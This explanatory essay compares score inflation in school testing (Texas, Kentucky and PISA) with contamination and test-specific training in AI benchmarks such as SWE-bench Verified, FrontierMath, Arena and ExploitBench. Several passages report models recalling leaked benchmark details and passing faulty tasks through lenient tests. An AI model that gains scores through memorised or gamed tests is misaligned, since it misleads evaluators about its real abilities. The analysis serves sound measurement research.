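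Arena now puts many of these choices in the names of its entries. In July 2026 it listed Claude Opus 5 on its text leaderboard at both "high" and "max" effort. That month it also added GPT-5.6 Sol to its coding leaderboard twice at the same effort, once with the harness from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and once without it. Entering a model at several settings gives a company several chances at a high rank, as testing private variants does, but here the lower scores are also public.

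People can easily leave out the labels when they repeat the results. In November 2026 Arena added Claude Fable 5.2 to its text leaderboard at "max" effort and to its web development leaderboard at "xhigh" effort. Anyone who quotes both ranks as Fable 5.2's is combining results from two configurations, and a customer who runs the model at a cheaper setting may not get either level of performance.

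A model can also change while its name stays the same. On 12 July 2026 Arena recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onwards. Arena gave no reason in the changelog, but Anthropic had re-released the model with a new safety classifier. The older votes were probably for a version people could no longer use.

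## When does preparing students for a test spoil its results?

A ranking can mislead even if it includes every student, province and model version, because test-takers can prepare for the test. Preparation isn't bad in itself, since good teaching also raises scores, and a ministry that improves its schools deserves the higher rank.

A test is only a sample of a subject. Fifty questions represent several years of mathematics, much as a thousand voters in an opinion poll represent a country. The score is informative only if students would have done about as well on questions that weren't asked. Preparation that improves only their answers to likely questions causes score inflation, meaning that scores rise more than the ability the test is meant to measure. Daniel Koretz, a testing expert at Harvard, has studied this problem since the early 1990s.

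### Four ways to raise a score

*Toward a framework for validating gains under high-stakes conditions* (Koretz, McCaffrey and Hamilton, 2001) classifies forms of test preparation by how they affect the meaning of a score gain. The simplest form is better teaching. If a school adds lessons or explains fractions more clearly, its students learn more mathematics and will do better on any sensible mathematics test.

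Shifting time towards tested topics is harder to judge. Suppose a course has ten equally important topics and the exam always covers the same six. Students know 60% of the material in every topic. Their teacher then moves lessons from the four untested topics to the six tested ones, where students' knowledge rises to 70%, while in the other four it falls to 45%. The exam score goes up by 10 points, but knowledge of the whole course hasn't changed:

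0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 45% = 60%

Ho and Polikoff (2025), in *Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education*, describe a comparison of 138 pairs of American state tests and the curriculum standards behind them. Some parts of the standards went untested year after year, which gives teachers the chance to concentrate on the parts that are tested. Schools can also move time from one subject to another, such as from art to mathematics. That can produce a real gain in mathematics, but the mathematics score doesn't show what students didn't learn in art.

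Coaching means practising features of the test itself, such as how to rule out wrong answers in multiple-choice questions. A little coaching can make a score more accurate, because a student unfamiliar with the format may lose marks for reasons unrelated to mathematics. More than that mostly raises the score without improving the student's mathematics. Cheating never improves ability, and Education Next's *Cheating to the Test* describes American educators doing it in ways that range from giving subtle hints to altering results.

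Schools can also concentrate on particular students. Brookings' *The costs of misusing test based accountability in schools* mentions "bubble students", whom schools prioritize because of their effect on the school's results. A school judged by its pass rate gains most by raising the scores of students just below the pass mark. PISA, however, ranks countries by their average score, so a point gained by a weak student counts as much as one gained by a student near a threshold.

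### Checking a gain with a second test

Researchers can detect score inflation by comparing gains on the test that matters with gains on another test of the same subject, which nobody had a reason to prepare for. The second is called an audit test. Since the two tests have different scales, researchers divide each gain by the standard deviation of the scores:

standardized gain = (later mean − earlier mean) / standard deviation

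In the 1990s, Texas students had to pass the Texas Assessment of Academic Skills to graduate from high school, and its scores affected teachers' and principals' evaluations and sometimes their pay. Scores rose so fast that people spoke of a "Texas miracle". *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared the Texas scores with those on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test that is given to a sample of students and has no consequences for them or their teachers.

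From 1994 to 1998, fourth-grade reading scores on the Texas state test rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations, depending on the racial or ethnic group. On NAEP, the audit test, they rose by only 0.13 for white students and 0.15 for students of colour, or about 30% to 40% of the state-test gain. NAEP reading scores rose by about as much in the rest of the country. In fourth-grade mathematics, Texas gained 0.25 to 0.43 standard deviations on NAEP over a slightly earlier four-year period, well ahead of the national trend, but its gains on the state test were larger still.

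The score gap between black and white students also shrank on the state test but grew slightly on NAEP. By the end, the gap on the state test was about half the size of the gap on NAEP. Part of the narrowing may have happened because the state test was too easy. If white students were already near full marks, they had less room to improve.

Klein and colleagues first became suspicious in a smaller study of about 2,000 fifth-graders at 20 Texas schools. The students took the state tests and, a few weeks later, three other tests in science and mathematics. Schools that did well on one of the three outside tests usually did well on the others, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.88 (1 means perfect agreement and 0 no relationship). But the correlations between schools' averages on the state tests and the outside tests ranged from −0.07 to 0.21. The 20 schools were all in one part of Texas and can't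 represent the whole state, but chance probably doesn't explain so large a difference.

Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* objected that students would naturally improve more on a test designed around their state's curriculum than on a general one. This is a fair point and could explain part of the gap. If Texas schools had started teaching a kind of reading that NAEP hardly covered, their students could have learned a lot without scoring much higher on NAEP. But parents who heard about the miracle presumably thought their children had become much better readers in general, and the NAEP scores don't support that.

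Audit tests have errors of their own. Klein and colleagues noted evidence that Texas was excluding more students with disabilities while the country as a whole was excluding fewer, so even the NAEP gains may have been too high. NAEP is also imprecise over short periods. *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026), a study of state trends from 2009 to 2024, estimated its reliability for two-year changes at 0.49, which means that about half of the variation between states' changes is noise.

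A comparison across many states is therefore more convincing than one from a single state. Using 628 state trends, reardon and colleagues found that gains on state tests exceeded gains on NAEP by an average of 0.05 standard deviations every two years, or 5 points on PISA's scale. The gap in Texas reading had earlier grown roughly two to three times as fast. The more recent gap could come from teaching to the test, cheating or differences in what the tests cover, and the scores can't separate these causes.

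### When every state was above average

In the 1980s, John J. Cannell, a doctor, found that every US state that used nationally standardized tests reported an average above the national average. This became known as the Lake Wobegon effect, after a fictional town where all the children are above average.

Cannell found that every state scored above the national average. Phelps (2017), a critic of the usual account of score inflation, calls this "a mathematical impossibility", but it can happen. A test publisher typically calculates the national average from one sample of students and keeps using it for years, so every state can beat the old average if schools everywhere improve in the meantime. Cannell's finding still needed explaining, but a single test couldn't show how much of the rise in scores was real.

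People also disagreed about the cause. Cannell blamed dishonest educators and lax security, while many education researchers blamed the pressure of high-stakes testing. Phelps objects that the tests Cannell studied had no stakes. About twenty states had high-stakes tests of their own by then, but according to Phelps's essay *Teaching to the test*, Cannell analysed only the one in Texas, because the others couldn't be compared with a national benchmark.

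Koretz told Tes that formal rewards and punishments aren't necessary for preparation to spoil results. He said teachers only have to believe that scores are what will matter for them. The dispute affects the remedy, because keeping the questions secret makes cheating harder but doesn't stop a teacher from dropping topics that never appear on the test.

### Can anyone coach students for PISA?

PISA gives students and teachers much weaker reasons to prepare than the Texas test did. Students get no grade, and a school that takes part in one round may not be selected for the next. The pressure falls mainly on ministries. Going by Koretz's argument, though, teachers would probably start to treat PISA like other high-stakes tests if a ministry told schools that their results mattered.

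Sampling also makes coaching easier. Texas schools had to prepare whole year groups, but a government that wanted to coach England's 2025 PISA entrants could have reached all 5,619 pupils, in 183 schools, in a few weeks.

Coaching might not work on students who have nothing to gain and may not try very hard. Brunner, Artelt and colleagues (2007), in *Coaching for the PISA test*, investigated this in Germany by testing students before and after coaching. They studied reading and mathematics separately, with students from the academic Gymnasium and the Hauptschule, the least academic of the traditional secondary tracks. Coaching improved scores substantially only when combined with a pretest. The study was a quasi-experiment without full random assignment, so differences between the groups could have affected the result. But it suggests that a lesson on PISA wouldn't do much unless students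 also took a practice test, which any serious coaching programme would include.

A much larger experiment measured the effect of practice alone. *Learning Mathematics Problem Solving through Test Practice*, by Avvisati and Borgonovi (2020), who both worked at the OECD, relied on PISA's random assignment of booklets to students. In 2012, 19,355 students in 32 countries took a two-hour paper test, which contained between half an hour and an hour and a half of mathematics depending on the booklet. They then took a 40-minute mathematics test on a computer. No question appeared in both tests, and nobody told the students which answers they had got right.

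An extra hour of mathematics in the first test raised the score on the second by 2.3 points, with a standard error of 0.8. This effect is small, but close to the 3 points a country gains by excluding 5% of its students if they score 60 points below the rest. Boys gained 4.1 points, while girls gained almost nothing.

The researchers suggest that five extra hours, spread over time, might add about a tenth of a standard deviation, or 10 points. This assumes that each hour helps as much as the last. In their data, students with an extra half-hour of mathematics gained 2.4 points, and so did those with a full extra hour. The estimates are too uncertain to rule out a steady rise, but they give little reason to expect one.

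Avvisati and Borgonovi conclude that the students got better at solving mathematics problems and not just at taking tests. Every group had spent two hours on a test of some kind, and extra mathematics practice made no clear difference to the scores of another 19,481 students whose second test covered general problem-solving. This is good evidence against a general improvement in test-taking, but it doesn't rule out a gain specific to PISA's style of mathematics question, because both mathematics tests came from the same developers. By the OECD's rough conversion, 2.3 points is more than a month of schooling. Students probably didn't learn that much new mathematics in an hour without feedback, so some of the gain may have come from recalling what they already knew.

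Longer courses can have larger effects. *The Effect of Admissions Test Preparation* cites a 1999 study that estimated that commercial coaching for the SAT, the American college admissions test, raises mathematics scores by 13 to 18 points. Researchers usually call this small because the SAT's standard deviation is roughly 100 points, like PISA's. It may well be small for one student, but country rankings depend on smaller differences. An extra 13 points would have put Belgium ahead of the United States in PISA science in 2025.

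### PISA's defences

The OECD warns in its technical standards that "training to the test" would heavily degrade PISA's data. Standard 5.1 keeps the test materials secret from everyone except students during the test and approved staff who have agreed to confidentiality arrangements.

Under Standard 5.2, participating schools, students and teachers should receive only general information in advance. The standard calls formal training in the skills or knowledge from PISA items inappropriate if it is intended to raise scores. Formal training means standardized teaching material combined with feedback from an instructor, a machine or other participants, and can include lectures, drills and practice tests. The German experiment suggests that this is the right thing to forbid, since practice tests and coaching raised scores when combined.

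The OECD lets schools show students a set of released questions so that they know what to expect and feel less anxious, but schools may not combine these questions into a practice PISA test. Each PISA session begins with a short introduction to the software and question formats, which gives all students the same basic familiarity with them.

The weakness of Standard 5.2 is that it depends partly on intention and applies only to participants. A ministry that rewrites its national curriculum around PISA-style problems can reasonably say that it wants students to learn the skills, and most of those students will never sit PISA. The OECD could hardly forbid such a rewrite, because influencing what schools teach is one of the reasons governments take part.

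Giving students different questions makes narrow preparation less useful. In 2012 the main paper test had 13 half-hour blocks: seven of mathematics, three of reading and three of science. (Some countries used easier versions of certain blocks.) There were 13 booklets, each containing four blocks, and each block appeared in four booklets. The whole test contained six and a half hours of material, but no student saw more than two hours of it. A leaked block would have helped only 4 in 13 students, and only with a quarter of their test. The adaptive test that has since replaced the booklets also gives students different questions.

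Texas made preparation much easier by publishing its questions after each test and writing new ones that looked very similar. Koretz told Education Week (2008) that people can inflate scores only if they know something about the coming test, not just past ones. PISA's secrecy and variety make its exact questions hard to predict, though anyone can study the released ones to learn the style.

### How link items connect two years

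PISA also needs secrecy to compare results across rounds. If students got 60% of the questions right in 2022 and 55% in 2025, the students might have become weaker or the questions harder. To tell these apart, PISA reuses some secret questions, called link items, from an earlier round.

The statistical model resembles the one Arena uses for battles between chatbots, with a question in place of one of the models. In its simplest form, a student of ability θ facing a question of difficulty *b* has:

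chance of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^(*b* − θ))

In outline, the linking works like this:

1. Statisticians estimate the difficulty of each question from the answers in the first year.
2. The test's developers keep some of those questions secret and mix them with new ones in the next round.
3. Statisticians assume that the reused questions are as difficult as before, and use the new students' answers to them to place those students on the old scale.
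4. They then use the same students' answers to the new questions to work out how difficult those are.
5. They check whether any reused question has become unusually easy or hard compared with the others, and stop treating it as a link if it has.

A leak breaks the assumption in the third step. The table shows an example with an average student whose real ability hasn't changed. In this example, the link items have a difficulty of 0, and the formula converts success rates into abilities.

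| | Right on link items | Right on new items | Estimated ability | Estimated difficulty of new items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 60% | – | 0.41 | – |
| 2025, no leak | 60% | 50% | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 2025, after a leak | 66% | 50% | 0.66 | 0.66 |

After the leak, students seem to have improved by 0.26 (the table's figures are rounded). If one unit of ability equals a standard deviation, that is 26 PISA points, or more than a year of schooling. The leak of some questions has inflated the whole scale. Students did no better on the new questions, but the model now overestimates how hard those questions are, and so overestimates the ability shown by students' answers to them.

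If all the link items leak equally, comparing them with one another won't reveal the leak. If only five out of 40 leak, and each becomes easier by 0.5, the average difficulty of the 40 falls by 0.06, or about 6 points. Those five will stand out from the rest, so statisticians can remove them.

The effect also depends on where the questions leak. If they circulate in every country, every country's trend rises and the ranking may hardly change. If they leak in one country, its students do unexpectedly well on the old questions compared with students elsewhere. That country can gain a few places, but statisticians have a good chance of noticing the odd pattern in its answers.

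Even without a leak, a different choice of link items would give a slightly different trend. Statisticians call this linking error and add it to the sampling errors:

standard error of the trend = √(SE_first² + SE_second² + linking error²)

If each year's mean has a standard error of 2 points and the linking error is also 2, a country's score has to change by 6.8 points to be statistically significant, compared with 5.5 for a gap between two countries in the same round. As reardon and colleagues point out, testing more students doesn't reduce linking error. More link items would reduce it, but the OECD can't publish those questions for outsiders to inspect.

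### Tests worth teaching to

Many educators think schools should teach to a good test. Ho and Polikoff describe standards-based reform in the United States as an effort to set out what students should learn and test it, to encourage teachers to teach it. In a 2011 defence of teaching to the test, a Wilson Quarterly writer argued that teachers have a legal and ethical duty to cover the required material, but accepted that drilling students in test formats and taking time from untested subjects can do harm. Avvisati and Borgonovi cite research showing that tests have sometimes broadened what schools teach.

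This is a good argument for writing better tests, but it doesn't show that their scores can be trusted. When the US education secretary, Lamar Alexander, proposed tests "worth teaching to" in 1991, a researcher from the RAND Corporation pointed out in Education Week's *Question & Answer* (1991) that even a test of that kind can make students seem to know more than they do. In the example of the ten topics, all six tested topics may be worth learning, but the score doesn't measure what students know about the other four. Koretz (2005) therefore argues in *Alignment, High Stakes, and the Inflation of Test Scores* that matching a test to the curriculum isn't enough to prevent inflation.

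In the 1990s, Kentucky based its state assessment on curriculum standards, as reformers recommended, yet Koretz told Education Week that it produced some of the most serious score inflation in the research literature. From 1992 to 1994, fourth-grade reading scores rose sharply on the state test but fell slightly on NAEP.

Kentucky's NAEP reading scores did rise later, between 1994 and 1998. The gain was in doubt at first because the state had excluded students with disabilities from the 1998 test. *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant* (Hoff, 1999) reports that a researcher compared the excluded students with similar ones who had taken the state's own reading test, and concluded that the gain was as large as first reported. The reforms may have helped students eventually, but that doesn't make the earlier state scores accurate.

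The same distinction applies to a country that reshapes its lessons around PISA. Its students may benefit from more practice using mathematics in unfamiliar situations, and TIMSS could serve as a rough audit test of whether their mathematics has improved more generally. If scores rise on both tests, better teaching is a likely explanation. A rise on PISA alone is harder to interpret, because TIMSS is closer to the school curriculum and might miss a real improvement in the skills PISA is designed to measure.

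## When does training a model for a benchmark spoil its results?

AI developers can prepare a model for a test far more thoroughly than a school can prepare its students. Some of this preparation would count as cheating in any exam. If a model's training data contains a benchmark's questions or answers, the model may recall answers instead of working them out. This problem, called contamination, often happens by accident, because developers collect much of their training text from the web, where people post and discuss benchmark questions.

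A developer can also train a model on thousands of multiple-choice questions because popular benchmarks use that format, while leaving out the benchmarks' own questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this training on the test task. They consider it acceptable, or at least unavoidable, but found that it can badly distort comparisons between models.

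### Why deleting leaked questions isn't enough

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions and a model has seen 50 of them with their answers. It gets all 50 right, and 60% of the others, so it scores 62%. In general:

score inflation = leaked share × (success on leaked items − success on other items)

If a tester finds and deletes the 50 questions the model has already seen, the score falls to 60%, as it should. Now suppose the model has seen none of the questions but has practised on 100,000 similar ones, which raised its success rate from 60% to 70%. Deleting 50 or even 500 questions at random would leave the score at about 70%. Whether the extra 10 points are score inflation depends on how much the practice also helps with other tasks.

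*Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a careful search for leaks. The researchers compared all 1,535 of their training tasks with 3,251 items from other people's benchmarks, including three versions of Terminal-Bench, looking for shared passages, near-duplicates and tasks with the same meaning. Such a search can find copies, but deleting them doesn't change the purpose of the training, which is to make models better at long command-line tasks like those Terminal-Bench tests.

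Preparation can start even earlier, when developers choose the general text for pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) scored a sample of documents by their similarity to benchmark examples, then trained a simple classifier to find similar documents in the whole collection. By default, it kept the top 10% of the text, which didn't have to contain any benchmark questions.

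Outsiders can rarely check for either problem. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that most models have no public figures on how much their training data overlap with test data, and that nobody can measure the overlap directly without access to the training data.

### Giving every model the same practice

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues estimated the effect of practice without seeing anyone's training data. They gave two tests, MMLU and the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, to 56 base models, which have been pretrained but not yet turned into chatbots. They compared models from before and after November 2023, around when developers began to report practices such as mixing instructions and answers into pretraining text.

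Newer models might do better simply because their developers used more computing power. To allow for this, the researchers fitted the formula:

accuracy = α × max(0, log *C* − *c*) + θ × *N* + *r*

Here *C* is the amount of pretraining computation, *c* is the point at which models start to beat guessing, and *r* is the score from guessing. *N* is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the average lead of newer models over older ones with the same amount of computation.

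The newer models led the older ones by 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The researchers then gave every model the same extra training, using about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice benchmarks before retesting on MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems before retesting on GSM8K. The lead shrank to half a point on both benchmarks and was no longer statistically significant. The older models improved a lot and the newer ones much less, presumably because the newer ones had already had this kind of training.

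Two further experiments support that explanation. In the first, the researchers gave the extra training only to copies of the older models, which then beat the originals by 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K, much as the newer models had. In the second, both groups got more practice, and the lead vanished.

The second experiment used ARC and HellaSwag, two benchmarks that testers usually score by checking which answer the model rates as most likely to follow the question. Newer models had no clear advantage on either. But when the researchers listed the four options and asked the models to pick one, as MMLU does, the newer models were well ahead on the same questions. If the newer models had memorized the questions, they should have been ahead in both formats.

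This doesn't prove that the older models were already as good at mathematics as the newer ones. A model can learn some real mathematics from 600,000 problems, so the extra training may have taught the older models things that newer ones had already learned. But a developer could have produced much of the apparent progress this way, using very little computation compared with pretraining.

### What equal practice does to rankings

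In a follow-up, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tested 61 models on 24 benchmarks. For each benchmark, they trained a copy of every model on practice questions from that benchmark, making 1,464 trained copies in all. They measured how well two benchmarks' rankings agreed with Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs that both benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. If there are no ties:

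share of pairs in the same order = (1 + τ) / 2

After the practice, two benchmarks agreed on which of two models was better about 88% of the time on average, up from about 76% before it (the average τ rose from 0.52 to 0.76). Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

Agreement doesn't prove that a ranking is right, but one would expect this increase if unequal practice had been causing much of the disagreement. The researchers had also left out six benchmarks because of anomalies, such as extra training that failed to help more than a fifth of the models, so the method had a good chance of working on the remaining 24.

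Many benchmarks have no suitable practice questions, and the choice of practice material can greatly affect a model's score. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, trained one small model separately on 1,000 examples from each of several collections. Its accuracy on a set of mathematics problems varied by over 16 points depending on the collection.

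An alternative is to let the model practise on the benchmark's own questions, with the answer to only one of them. The model starts with that question to learn the format. It then answers each of the others several times, and the training rewards it for matching its own most common answer. Using a different first question changed the final score by less than a point.

Wang and Heckel used this method to check claims about reasoning. Researchers had trained versions of a base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, to reason better, and these versions led the original by 27 points on average. After equal practice, the lead almost disappeared, although versions trained on the answers of a much stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, kept an advantage. When Wang and Heckel let models practise on only half of the exam's questions, without the answers, the models did about as well on the other half, which suggests that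 the practice was not simply a way of cheating.

### When equal practice is better than a ban

PISA mostly tries to prevent preparation, for example by forbidding formal training on skills from its items. A similar ban on contamination makes sense for AI, because no developer needs a benchmark's answers in its training data, and someone with access to the data could look for them.

A ban on training on the test task would be much harder to write, because benchmarks test the same things customers pay for, such as answering questions, fixing code and following instructions. Honest companies would have to give up useful training, and dishonest ones could ignore the ban because outsiders can't see their training data. Giving every model the same practice before testing avoids both problems, since the tester doesn't need to know how a company trained its model or why.

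Giving every model the same practice before a test is most useful when the buyer plans to train the model further anyway. A hospital that will adapt a model to its own records wants to know which model will be best after that training. On a benchmark of hospital cases, Wang and Heckel found that testing without practice badly underestimated base models, which became about as accurate as doctors after practice.

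A model's ordinary score is still useful to someone who will use it without further training, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. Testers can't freely retrain most of the models at the top of today's leaderboards, because the companies don't release them for download. These studies used much smaller and older models. Equal practice also doesn't correct for contamination, because a model that has memorized the answers keeps that advantage when its rivals practise on similar questions.

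### Checking old scores with new questions

Researchers found score inflation in Texas schools by comparing students' scores on the state test with scores on a second test. AI testers can make a similar comparison by writing new questions of the same type and difficulty as a benchmark's old ones. A model that has memorized some of the old questions should do worse on the new ones.

The best-known example is GSM1k, from 2024. Researchers at Scale AI, a data company, wrote more than 1,000 new problems to match GSM8K in features such as the number of steps and the share of people who could solve them. In the final version of the paper, some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems than on GSM8K, but the leading models of the time showed little sign of a drop.

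In 2025 MathArena began testing models on mathematics contests soon after the questions came out, before developers could have trained on them. It found strong signs of contamination in the 2024 round of AIME, an American contest for school students. But the best models also did well on harder contests from 2025, so they weren't relying only on memory.

A comparison from September 2026 is more dramatic but harder to interpret. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* acknowledges concerns that models had learned about these flaws in training, so the company built a second set using flaws from the previous three months. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the original set and 39.0% on the new one. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, scored 78.5% and 5.5%.

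OpenAI didn't show that the two sets were equally difficult, and the newer flaws may be harder to exploit. We therefore can't tell from the drops how much of the old scores came from memory. But Astra's lead over Sol grew from 21.5 to 33.5 points, so Astra probably didn't get ahead by remembering the old flaws better.

A set like GSM1k is a weaker check than NAEP was in Texas. NAEP, the federal test, differed from the Texas test in style and content, so coaching for one didn't help much with the other. GSM1k is more like another year's paper from the same exam, so a model that has practised on thousands of similar problems should do equally well on old and new ones. To detect that kind of preparation, testers have to change the format or the type of task, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did with ARC and HellaSwag.

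### Practising on Arena's data

Memorized answers are of limited use on Arena because visitors keep typing in new requests. But a company can still train its models on the kinds of requests visitors make and the style of reply they like. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, by Singh and colleagues, estimated that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 models that anyone could download had together received less than a third.

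To see how useful such data could be, the researchers trained versions of one model with different shares of Arena data. They tested the versions on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult requests from Arena, using an AI judge to compare each reply with another model's. The win rate was 23.5% with no Arena data in the training mix and 49.9% with 70%. By Arena's rating formula, that increase would equal about 200 points, while a company that picks the highest-scoring of 27 equally good variants gains an average of 13 points from luck.

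The experiment shows that training on Arena data can greatly improve a model's results on Arena-style requests. It doesn't show that any company used the data this way, or that the gain would be as large on the real leaderboard, where people vote and rival companies may have similar data. Training on the data wouldn't necessarily be misconduct, because learning from real users' requests may make a model more useful to them. Unequal access is a stronger complaint, since the companies whose models appeared in the most battles received the most data.

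### How SWE-bench Verified lost its value

SWE-bench Verified became the standard coding benchmark after its release in August 2024, and companies quoted it in most major launches. But by early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. On 23 February, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that it would stop reporting scores on the benchmark, and advised others to do the same.

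In the company's audit of 138 tasks that o3 often failed, at least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in 59.4%:

- In 35.5%, the tests insisted on details that the task didn't require. One set of tests called a function by a name that the description never mentioned.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description had left out. One task described a single bug, but its tests also covered two others.
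- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous problems.

That makes about 82 faulty tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark. A model that solved every other task but none of these would score 83.6%, so a leading model at 80.9% could honestly gain only about 2.7 points more.

Some models still solved tasks that looked almost impossible, and GPT-5.2 solved 31 of them. In one, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that the task description didn't mention. GPT-5.2's written reasoning showed that it had learned the parameter from a later version of Django, the software it was supposed to fix. An experienced Django programmer might have known it too, so it can be hard to tell contamination from useful knowledge.

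To find clearer evidence, OpenAI then gave GPT-5 the answers and up to 15 turns per task to draw details out of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Gemini needed only a task's identification number. In the strongest cases, another AI model checked that GPT-5 hadn't given too much away. OpenAI didn't say how many tasks were affected, so we can't tell how many points contamination added to any model's score.

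Secrecy like PISA's couldn't have protected SWE-bench Verified, because its tasks came from open-source projects whose bug reports and fixes were already public. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, where it had found fewer and milder signs of contamination. The leading models' pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

OpenAI also withdrew its recommendation of the replacement benchmark after estimating that about 30% of it was faulty. In the audit described in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, software first flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of them broken, while human engineers judged 249 broken.

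If models failed every broken task, the best possible score would have been about 70%. One model scored 80.3%, so it must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Some had tests so lenient that an incomplete fix could pass. On others, the model may have met an unstated requirement by guessing or because its training data contained it.

No single benchmark has replaced SWE-bench. OpenAI's September 2026 table for GPT-6 Astra lists Terminal-Bench, DeepSWE and FrontierCode, among others, but neither version of SWE-bench. Epoch AI still has a page for SWE-bench Verified but labels the benchmark "Flawed".

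### Who could see FrontierMath's answers?

Epoch AI tried to prevent leaks from FrontierMath by using new problems and keeping almost all of them private. It developed the benchmark with more than 60 mathematicians and released it in November 2024, when the best models solved less than 2% of the problems. The first three tiers range from difficult undergraduate questions to research problems a doctoral student might meet. In 2025 Epoch added Tier 4, for which professors and other researchers typically spent weeks turning their own research into a problem whose answer software could check.

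OpenAI paid for the FrontierMath benchmark and owns its first 300 problems, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. Epoch can test any model on them, but it can't share them with other companies without OpenAI's written permission. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know about this arrangement. Epoch later said it should have told them more.

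OpenAI could see most of the solutions. In a statement that appears in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch said it had a verbal agreement that OpenAI wouldn't use the material for training. Epoch also created a held-out set, whose solutions OpenAI doesn't receive. If OpenAI's models had learned from the solutions the company could see, they should do worse on the held-out problems. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives the results for GPT-5.4 Pro:

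| | Solutions OpenAI could see | Held-out solutions | Score where OpenAI could see the solutions | Score on held-out problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 237 | 53 | 52% | 42% |
| Tier 4 | 28 | 20 | 25% | 55% |

Neither difference is statistically significant, and the two point in opposite directions. GPT-5 Pro, an earlier model, also did well on problems that OpenAI hadn't seen, which made up five of the eight it solved in Tier 4, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. These results are good evidence against large-scale cheating, but the sets are too small to rule out a modest advantage. In the first three tiers, only a gap of about 15 points or more would have been significant.

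A held-out set can also leak through testing. A tester who uses a company's own online service sends the company the questions, though not the answers. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* mentions that, for data security, Epoch ran one model from the Chinese company DeepSeek through a different provider.

### The wrong answers in the answer key

Many of FrontierMath's questions or answers turned out to be wrong. Epoch AI had reported in *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* that the models it tested had together solved 57% of the problems at least once, and guessed that repeated attempts wouldn't get them past 70%. Some of the problems that seemed out of reach were probably faulty.

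According to a Chinese news report, 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), OpenAI noticed more errors than expected while testing its models. Epoch AI then used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 to look for suspicious problems, and mathematicians checked them. On 11 May 2026, Epoch's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* warned that the review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the benchmark.

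A month later Epoch AI released a new version. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that Epoch corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed another 12, 42% in total. In Tier 4 it corrected 12 problems and removed seven, leaving 43. A revision this large makes scores from before and after June 2026 hard to compare.

In September, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the new Tier 4. The best score when the tier launched in July 2025 had been about 5%. Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that its scores could no longer distinguish the best models. Astra also solved the one problem no AI had solved before. The problem's author, Jay Pantone of Marquette University, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, while Astra's solution was quite close to his own.

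OpenAI's access to solutions can't explain this result. Two of the 43 problems are public, and Astra's score of 97.6% matches 40 of the remaining 41. Epoch removed only seven problems in total, so at least 13 of the 20 held-out problems, whose solutions OpenAI hadn't seen, must remain. Astra therefore failed at most one of these.

### Does a saturated benchmark mean real ability?

A model could score well on FrontierMath because its developer trained it heavily on problems with short, checkable answers. A better test is whether it can also do mathematics in another form, such as writing a full proof of a new result.

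A model can do well on problems whose solutions had not been published when it was trained. GPT-6 Astra helped to prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 186 apart, improving on the previous best bound of 240. In October 2026 it also took a test from First Proof (2026), a non-profit that sets research problems for AI systems and has experts grade the written solutions. First Proof published the human solutions only after the tests. Astra got seven of the ten problems right for a total of $36, and a more elaborate system that calls Astra many times got nine right for $1,888.

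Also in October, OpenAI released solutions or partial solutions to 372 open mathematics problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42% came with complete proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. These results came from an unreleased model, so they are better evidence about OpenAI's methods than about Astra's score. But a model can't have memorized a proof that nobody had found, and multiple-choice tricks don't help in writing one.

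OpenAI also reported how many problems it had tried, which is unusual. It had tried about 4,000, so it made progress on roughly 9%. The mathematician Terence Tao complained in a 2026 lecture that in most announcements of AI mathematics, "Successes are announced and failures are not." Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) quote that remark in *FrontierMath Erdős* and try to do better by giving every model the same 68 open problems from the work of Paul Erdős. A model gets one attempt at each, with a budget of $300, and has to write a proof in Lean.

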